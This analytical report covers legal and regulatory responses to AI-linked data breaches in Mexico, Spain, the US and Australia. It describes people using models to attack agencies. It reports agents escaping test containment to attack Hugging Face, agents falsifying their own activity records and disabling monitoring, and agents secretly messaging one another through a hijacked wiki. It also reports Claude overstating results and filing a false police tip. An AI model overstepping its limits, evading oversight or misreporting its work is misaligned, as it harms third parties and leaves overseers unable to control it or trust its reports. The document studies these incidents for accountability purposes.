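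The main weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the attacker's records, including text written by Claude. Anthropic had already warned that in a different campaign in 2025, Claude sometimes overstated its results and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The conversations are therefore good evidence that somebody attacked the agencies with Claude's help, but weaker evidence of how much data the attacker took. Only the agencies can determine the amount, by comparing the attacker's records with their own systems.

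### What the agencies admitted

Mexico's federal tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The national electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had entered its systems and said that only federal networks were affected, which casts some doubt on the tax authority's statement.

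These denials deserve some weight, but they do not refute the evidence. An intruder using a real employee's password can look like that employee in an access log, and employee logins were among the data Gambit listed. None of the three bodies has published an outside examination of its systems.

The denials also affect whether people must be notified. Mexican law requires a public body to tell people about a breach that significantly affects their rights, but only once it has confirmed the breach. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline has a similar weakness, as the Marriott case showed. People whose data is in the Mexican tax files have to rely on press reports of a foreign company's research.

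### A regulator inside the government

Until March 2025 an independent institute, the INAI, enforced data protection law in Mexico. Congress abolished it along with several other autonomous bodies, which the government said would save money and remove duplication. Its data protection work went to the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Government, whose head sits in the president's cabinet, so the executive branch now investigates data breaches at its own agencies.

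Valverde (2026) reported in March, in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, that the ministry had opened several investigations to establish whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their access. It is unclear whether these investigations concern Gambit's findings. According to Particle.news' *Mexico Opens Probe Into Suspected Breach of Public Personal Data*, the ministry began its inquiries on 31 December, eight weeks before Gambit published anything, and kept the names of the agencies confidential. Mexico had another large leak of government data at about the same time. According to TV Azteca, the federal digital agency acknowledged that somebody had misused valid passwords in that leak.

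The ministry's annual report gives some idea of what it does with such cases. Between September 2025 and June 2026 it opened 122 investigations into public bodies, according to El Economista's *Filtran datos en el IMSS, SAT e Hipotecaria Federal* (2026). It singled out four, and the attack described by Gambit is not among them:

- Nine national health institutes used a medical records system without the necessary security certificate, and the ministry gave them 40 working days to correct their policies and systems.
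- A social security employee copied a patient database and published it online.
- Ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files, infected a state mortgage bank.
- An official at the tax authority extracted one taxpayer's data, which then appeared online as a sample of data for sale.

In the tax authority's case, the ministry identified the official and an internal watchdog filed a criminal complaint. The ministry can evidently act against the tax authority's staff when it knows who is responsible. But the employee faced the consequences, and the agency that gave the employee access paid nothing. By contrast, the ministry fined companies a total of 118.5 million pesos, roughly $7 million, over the same period, and it is now drafting a new data protection law for the private sector.

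The abolition of the INAI only partly explains the lack of a public result. The old institute could not have fined the tax authority for a breach either, and generally had to refer officials to the agencies' own disciplinary bodies. But it could investigate without answering to the president and publish findings that embarrassed the government, much as the inspector general of the US personnel office did. Mexicans can claim compensation from the state for harm caused by its irregular conduct, but they would first have to prove a breach that the tax authority says it cannot find.

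### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said it uses examples of such misuse to improve Claude, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included additional checks that can interrupt misuse. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts.

Anthropic accepted that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards, while OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Gambit, however, says GPT-4.1 produced thousands of detailed reports. OpenAI and Gambit could both be right. A model might refuse to help break into a server but agree to summarise a stolen document because it cannot tell where the document came from.

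The timing reflects less well on the developers. The campaign ran until mid-February, and the public statements suggest that Gambit's research, rather than the companies' own monitoring, led to the decisive action. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to misuse its models but did not say when it identified them. A developer that notices such a campaign in its second week could stop most of the theft, so it matters whether either company saw warning signs in December.

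Data protection law offers little recourse against either developer, since neither ran the agencies' systems. But the stolen files passed through OpenAI's servers when the attacker asked GPT-4.1 to analyse them, so OpenAI may have held copies of Mexican citizens' records for a time. This does not make OpenAI responsible for the theft, and no regulator has said publicly that it is investigating whether the company held copies. Still, a developer in this position should be able to say what it kept and when it deleted it. No regulator has settled in this case the wider question of whether a developer should answer for its customers' crimes.

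### The attacker

Copying information from a protected state computer without permission is a crime under Mexico's federal penal code, with a maximum of two years in prison for the basic offence. Fraud or identity theft could add to the sentence. Prosecutors have announced no charges, and the account bans remain the only known consequence for the attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably hold the best leads. A person who uses a commercial model leaves behind an account, and often a payment record and the IP addresses they connected from. Mexican prosecutors can ask for these records through the American authorities. There is no public sign that Mexico has done so.

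Banning accounts after attacks has not ended this kind of crime in the region. On 21 October 2026 the security company Straiker reported that a group it called CyberCartel, with possible links to Mexico, had used Claude and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to attack more than 400 banks in Latin America (Tribuna, *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques*, 2026).

### Spain's first reported agent case

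In Spain the attacked organisation reported the breach itself. On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of the AEPD, described the report in the agency's web post *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. An AI agent running on a well-known language model had logged in to the organisation's system, searched on its own for weaknesses in an application and found one. It could then change personal data and access invoices.

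Few breaches involve altered data. Of the notices AEPD (2026) analysed for June, 418 involved a loss of confidentiality and 20 involved altered data. An organisation still has its customer list after someone copies it, but if someone alters the list, staff have to work out which entries are wrong before they can rely on any of them.

Everything the AEPD published came from the organisation's own notice, which the agency had not yet analysed. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the AEPD did not name the organisation or the model. The agency also did not say how many people were affected, how the agent got working login details or who was behind it. Pérez Bes added that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone had compromised its provider, or that the provider had designed the tool for malicious purposes.

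Some coverage went further than the AEPD. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) described an agent "acting on its own", although Pérez Bes had written that a third party appeared to have used the agent to link the stages of the attack. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) drew the better conclusion that somebody had deliberately used the agent, and that it had not gone astray during other work. Prosecutors would therefore have a human suspect to look for.

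"First" here means the first case that an organisation recognised and reported as the work of an AI agent. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, because a victim often sees only the commands that reached its server and may not know whether a person or a program chose them. The AEPD received 518 breach notices in June 2026, up from 227 in June 2025, but this rise is not evidence of a wave of AI attacks, because one breach at a large supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file a notice each. Pérez Bes said that a single case did not establish a trend.

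The agency told organisations to change four things, which Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*, sets out in full:

- Risk assessments should cover attacks that use AI explicitly, since a general mention of malware or unauthorised access is not enough.
- Organisations should check whether response procedures designed for human attackers are fast enough.
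- They should guard accounts and access keys more closely, especially those with excessive permissions, because an agent that obtains one can reach several services before anyone notices.
- They should support human supervision with automatic systems for detecting and containing an attack.

This blog post creates no new legal duty, but it may still count against an organisation later, as CERT-EU's warning could against the Commission. A Spanish company that suffers a similar attack in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, particularly if its risk assessment does not mention AI.

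The AEPD has announced no penalty. If the organisation turns out to be a company, the AEPD could fine it for poor security, but if it is a public body, Spanish law allows only a reprimand and corrective orders. In October the AEPD advised people who use AI agents to set clear limits and avoid giving permanent authorisations, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

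### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In November 2025, before the Mexican attack began, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious one. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion.

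In this case the developer found the misuse itself. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and informed the authorities. It did not publish the victims' names, and security researchers complained that it had released too little technical evidence for others to check its claims.

Later that month the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared at a hearing on 17 December. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for AI regulation to be made a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by companies that wanted rules to shut out their competitors. The hearing dealt mainly with how to defend against such attacks, and Anthropic attended as a witness that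 had reported a crime, a very different position from Facebook's in 2018.

### South Korea's banks

In early October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung warned that "signs have emerged of AI being used" in breaches of commercial banks, while authorities were still investigating whether AI had played any part, as IBTimes UK's *South Korea President Warns 'Signs Have Emerged of AI Being Used'* (2026) reported. Customers' information had reportedly leaked, and regulators warned of fraud.

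The answer may help investigators find the attackers, but regulators do not need it to act against the banks. South Korea has recently imposed heavy penalties for ordinary hacks. In August 2025, its data protection authority fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won (roughly $97 million) over the theft of data on some 23 million subscribers.

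## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: the response in the United States

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas people directed the AI in the Mexican and Spanish cases. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. American officials have responded mainly through state consumer protection law. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, Alabama and California issued subpoenas, and California sued the company on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on the case.

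### The intrusion, and whether it exposed personal data

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was used or who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

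The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack, which began on 11 July. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how an automated program would score the agents' tests.

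The agents are not known to have taken anyone's personal data. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. On 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and it promised to contact anyone affected. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

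The answer matters because breach laws apply only to personal data. Under the GDPR, a list of staff names in one of those internal datasets would make the intrusion a personal data breach, but most American state laws require more than a name. A password that one server uses to reach another is not information about a person, so neither system covers it. Alabama's attorney general called the incident a "massive artificial intelligence data breach", but is investigating it under a law on deceptive trade practices.

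METR's report has limits as evidence. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It acknowledged that some of its wording was influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. METR was still more independent than the assessor Facebook paid, and it saw more than 1,000 complete records of what individual agents had done.

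Those records are not fully reliable either, because some agents had falsified parts of their own. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Reconstructing the attack therefore requires OpenAI's original files, including ones the company might not think relevant.

### Letters and subpoenas

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's admission, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the first formal demand, a letter from 15 states to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The states demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant evidence, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it can show that it can run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

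The letter covered anything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including OpenAI's use of other companies' accounts or services, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. All the signatories were Republicans. The states' own lists of signatories differ slightly. Iowa's includes Arkansas, while Pennsylvania's has Alaska instead (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

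A letter like this cannot force a company to stop testing, and the states did not ask a court to order a stop. But the letter meant OpenAI could no longer say that it did not expect a lawsuit, and a company that expects one has to keep the relevant evidence. If files went missing after 3 August, a judge could penalise the company or tell a jury to assume that they were unfavourable to it.

Alabama went further on 24 August by announcing a subpoena, which legally requires an answer, to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

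In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. At the end of September, his office announced that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

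California complains that it received little from OpenAI beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena, and openly refusing to hand over documents is very different from misleading investigators, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber. The federal obstruction offence in Sullivan's case covers only proceedings before federal agencies and Congress, so it would not apply to a state investigation.

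### Little public sign of federal action

The states have acted largely alone. There is no public sign that the FTC or the Justice Department has brought a case against OpenAI over the intrusion, although Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement agencies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a broad AI bill supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic is pending in Congress.

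The FTC could bring much the same deception case as California. But OpenAI is not known to be under an FTC order, so a first case would probably end without a fine, as Uber's did.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business itself. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later. For now, no executive is a defendant. In contrast, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable in a June suit over ChatGPT.

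The complaint relies on two laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. When the attorney general sues under it, the state only has to show that a false statement was likely to deceive people, not that anybody relied on it or lost money.

California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. Similar claims about broken security promises helped the FTC obtain settlements from Equifax and Uber. This is the strongest part of the state's case because it doesn't require proof that personal data was stolen or that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. OpenAI can reply that a promise of robust monitoring is too vague to be false, so the state will need specific,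 dated statements that OpenAI's own records contradict.

Some of the evidence in California's complaint comes from OpenAI itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

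The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Traditional examples include a blocked road or a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood. In California, the term covers conditions that harm health, or interfere with the comfortable use of property, for a whole community or a considerable number of people. States have tried to extend the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

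California's case against OpenAI is closer to the polluting factory than either of those, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and the trouble spread from its operations to other people's. The harm is harder to show. Barmann reports that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals and banks, but the known intrusions have done nothing on that scale. The court would have to accept that the continuing risk, together with the break-ins so far, already interferes with rights that the public shares. The California Attorney General's Office answers in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But every company with an internet connection already pays to protect itself from human hackers, so the state will have to show what OpenAI's tests add to that cost.

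### Was the attack foreseeable?

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task, and that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed during testing the safeguards it puts into its public products, and in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

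The last allegation is the most damaging if the state can prove it. The others are weaker than they sound. Such tests often require removing safeguards, because a model that refuses to attempt a cyberattack reveals little about whether it could carry one out. The adequacy of the containment for a model without safeguards matters more. OpenAI's public warnings show that it understood the general danger, but not that it expected its own agents to attack a particular company that July.

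Relying on those warnings also makes a developer that disclosed the risk easier to sue on this theory than one that said nothing, because the warnings, unlike the inspector general's reports in the OPM case, came from the defendant itself. A court can reduce this problem by treating early warnings as background and focusing on the signs that appeared in the weeks before the attack.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because it may include trivial events as well as serious ones, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details. In a separate lawsuit, four non-profit organisations say that several companies are investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events by their own models. The two figures cannot be compared because there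 is no accepted definition of such an event. At least one of the other known incidents involved the Australian government's health systems.

### What the state wants

According to Boone, California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. Barmann reports that the suit seeks damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which go to the government and not to anyone harmed.

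Those penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading safety claim and there were a million of them. Courts have wide discretion and rarely award anything near the maximum, so the orders on testing may prove more important than the penalties.

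OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Other developers have had such incidents, but this is a weak legal defence, because a prosecutor may start with the most serious case and similar conduct by others is no excuse. It is a better argument about the remedy, because if the risk comes from the way the whole industry tests its models, an order binding one company will leave most of that risk in place.

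### The 2025 agreement and the frontier AI law

California already had two newer tools. The first came from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta could object to the change, but he chose not to after obtaining concessions. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed them as the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a promise to stay in the state. According to Shopifreaks, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

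The committee can halt the release of a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so blocking a release would not have stopped them. A court could still ask whether the committee reviewed those tests. The agreement is also less useful to California than the 2012 order was to the FTC in the Facebook case, because the parties to a broken agreement usually argue first about what the company promised.

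The second tool is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a different safety bill the year before, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that the act requires large developers to write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state. It also bans materially false statements about those risks.

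A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Theft of a model's internal parameters counts only if it has the same result.
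- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Deception by a model to undermine its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for that behaviour.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last of these could plausibly apply. It describes the kind of behaviour behind the falsified records that METR found, and OpenAI had set out to measure hacking, not deception. Whether the records showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is debatable. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the largest known agent intrusion in the United States.

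The maximum penalty under the act is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

| Legal route | What the state has to show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Up to $2,500 per violation, and court orders |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with rights the public shares | An order to remove the danger |
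| SB 53 | Breach of a specific duty, such as an unreported incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| 2025 agreement | A broken promise | Mainly an order to keep it |

The complaint's title page cites only the first two routes, and its introduction does not mention SB 53 or the 2025 agreement, but that does not rule either out. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to punish a violation of almost any other law, including SB 53. The accusation that OpenAI ignored its own policies would fit such a claim, because SB 53 penalises a developer that does not follow its published plan. But California probably did not need SB 53, since older laws let it seek broad changes and count violations per customer.

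### Why hacking law fits poorly

The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", but its title page cites no hacking law. The main federal offence, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when someone "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Some versions of the offence punish careless damage, but only when the access was intentional. California's computer crime law applies only when a person acts knowingly.

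An AI agent is not a person under these laws, and under federal law a company commits a crime when an employee commits it while doing their job, at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nothing public suggests that anyone did.

METR found that some agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. If a human tester had written that, it would be excellent evidence of a crime. Here it is evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that the agents went beyond what the company had asked them to do.

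The requirement of intent can be read broadly, but not broadly enough to cover the known facts. A person who uses a child or a deceived messenger to commit a crime is guilty of it, but only if they wanted the crime to happen. Courts also treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different cases, since a company that ignored clear signs could be close to this kind of knowledge, while one that missed them was only careless. The strongest criminal case would be against a developer that found its agents inside someone else's system and let them continue, but OpenAI says it did not know until the attack was over.

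Hugging Face would face the same obstacle if it sought compensation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but they must prove an intentional intrusion. A negligence claim would avoid the problem, because it depends only on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. So far the two companies have cooperated, and OpenAI contributed to the report that Hugging Face published in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

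### Anthropic's disclosure and the Philadelphia police

OpenAI's argument that it is not alone became stronger on 9 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

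A case in Philadelphia drew the most attention. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

The police had good reason to be annoyed, but probably had no legal right to faster notice. Breach laws did not apply because a false tip does not expose anyone's data, and SB 53 did not require a report because nobody was hurt. In Pennsylvania, making a false report to the police is a crime only if the person knows the report is false, so the problem of intent arises again.

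Anthropic's incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and the company published its own account before any attorney general had sued over them. That may explain why California has sued only OpenAI. But Anthropic also took weeks to notice what its models had done, and officers could easily have spent time on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

On 12 November the non-profits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an incident in which an AI agent bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote counts. The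 plaintiffs are seeking court orders but no money.

Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet that test by showing it had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. The non-profits will have to show something similar, and time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

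## OpenAI's agents abroad: the Australian health portal and the German wiki

OpenAI's agents had caused trouble abroad in the months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 June 2026, one of them entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that the government had not published. The prime minister condemned the company in September and promised new laws, but OpenAI has paid no penalty. In spring 2026, other OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki to send each other messages, and the company later filed an incident report with the European Commission. In Britain, the ICO has warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data when an AI system acts by itself.

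### What the agent reached in Australia

OpenAI had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme. Accounts differ on the date because it was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia.

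The portal lets the public produce reports on the use of Medicare services and spending on medicines. OpenAI later told the agency by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything.

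On this account, there was no personal data breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese treated that conclusion as provisional in September and fairly settled by November. The conclusion still depends heavily on OpenAI's own records, and neither side had published the agent's logs when the affair became public. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* names three other public bodies that the agent may have affected: the statistics institute, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

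### Twelve weeks without a notice

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the intrusion. By August it had admitted the attack on Hugging Face, and 15 American states had told it to preserve evidence. It knew how seriously governments took such incidents, so the delay is hard to excuse.

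The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. *Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal* (Kitson, 2026) adds that staff check the inbox once a day and that it often receives spam. Staff read the message on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of it nine days after the email arrived. Some officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

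The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concluded that the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice were "inadequate". It also found fault with the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks. Officials had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one, so nobody considered the wider implications early enough. An email to a general inbox was a poor way to report an intrusion, but Services Australia did not read it until the next afternoon, and the news took another week to reach the people who needed it.

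### Did the agent break in?

Two days after Albanese's announcement, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the website's code appeared to send every visitor to an area that required no login. If so, the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

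The evidence published since then mostly supports the government. Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, although a badly configured login would also count as one. More tellingly, OpenAI wrote in its apology that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The research lab Transluce linked the same groups of agents to attempted attacks on other websites in May and June, including the Australian statistics institute's. The archived code may still explain why some of the files were so easy to reach. A court might have to settle that point, because the main Australian hacking offence covers only data behind some form of access control.

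### The apology and the official inquiries

Albanese told reporters in New York that he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken far too long to inform the government. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, began a technical investigation. The government also set up a task force, and a parliamentary inquiry took up the case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, included the broader question of whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter AI-driven incidents.

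OpenAI apologised on 29 September in a blog post titled "How we will do better for Australia". It promised money for Australia's cyber defences, a local safety task force and tighter safeguards on its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI apologizes after rogue AI agent hacks Australian government website* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI's pledges are voluntary, so a regulator could not enforce them as the FTC can enforce its orders against Facebook and Uber.

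OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

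### What Australian law can do to an American developer

The government's bigger obstacle is what the law requires it to prove, not OpenAI's location. Australia's computer crime laws can apply to conduct abroad if its results occur in Australia, and its privacy and consumer laws cover foreign companies that do business there. OpenAI has many Australian customers.

| Law | What the authorities would have to prove | Maximum for a company |
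|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised | About A$200,000 |
| Privacy Act 1988 | A serious interference with people's privacy | A$50 million, three times the benefit or 30% of turnover over the period, whichever is highest |
| Australian Consumer Law | A false or misleading claim to consumers | The same as under the Privacy Act |

The hacking offence fails, as in the United States, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. Australian law makes it easier to attribute intent to a company. A court can find intent in a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the offence, or in the lack of a culture that required people to obey the law. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the act, and "agent" here means a person or company acting for it, not software.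 A conviction would also cost OpenAI less than many companies spend on a single lawsuit.

The Privacy Act could matter much more if an agent took personal data. It requires organisations to collect such data by lawful and fair means, so a regulator could argue that a developer whose agent copied patient records had collected them unlawfully. The regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. That argument does not apply here because there is no sign that the agent reached any patient records. The Act's duty to notify people also falls on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was Services Australia.

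Australian consumer law offers a route much like California's, and a case would also depend on specific claims about safety. In 2022 an Australian court ordered Google to pay A$60 million for misleading Android users about its collection of their location data.

Collecting money from a company is easier when it has something to lose in the country. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook argued that it did not carry on business in Australia, lost that argument in court and agreed to a A$50 million settlement in December 2024. The privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' images in 2021, but dropped further action in 2024 without any public confirmation that Clearview had complied. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. PM&C recommended that the government keep encouraging AI companies to set up research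 and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. A local presence would give a regulator something to act against, but a government that wants the investment may hesitate to use its powers.

### The laws Australia is planning

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Developers would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct they did not intend. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

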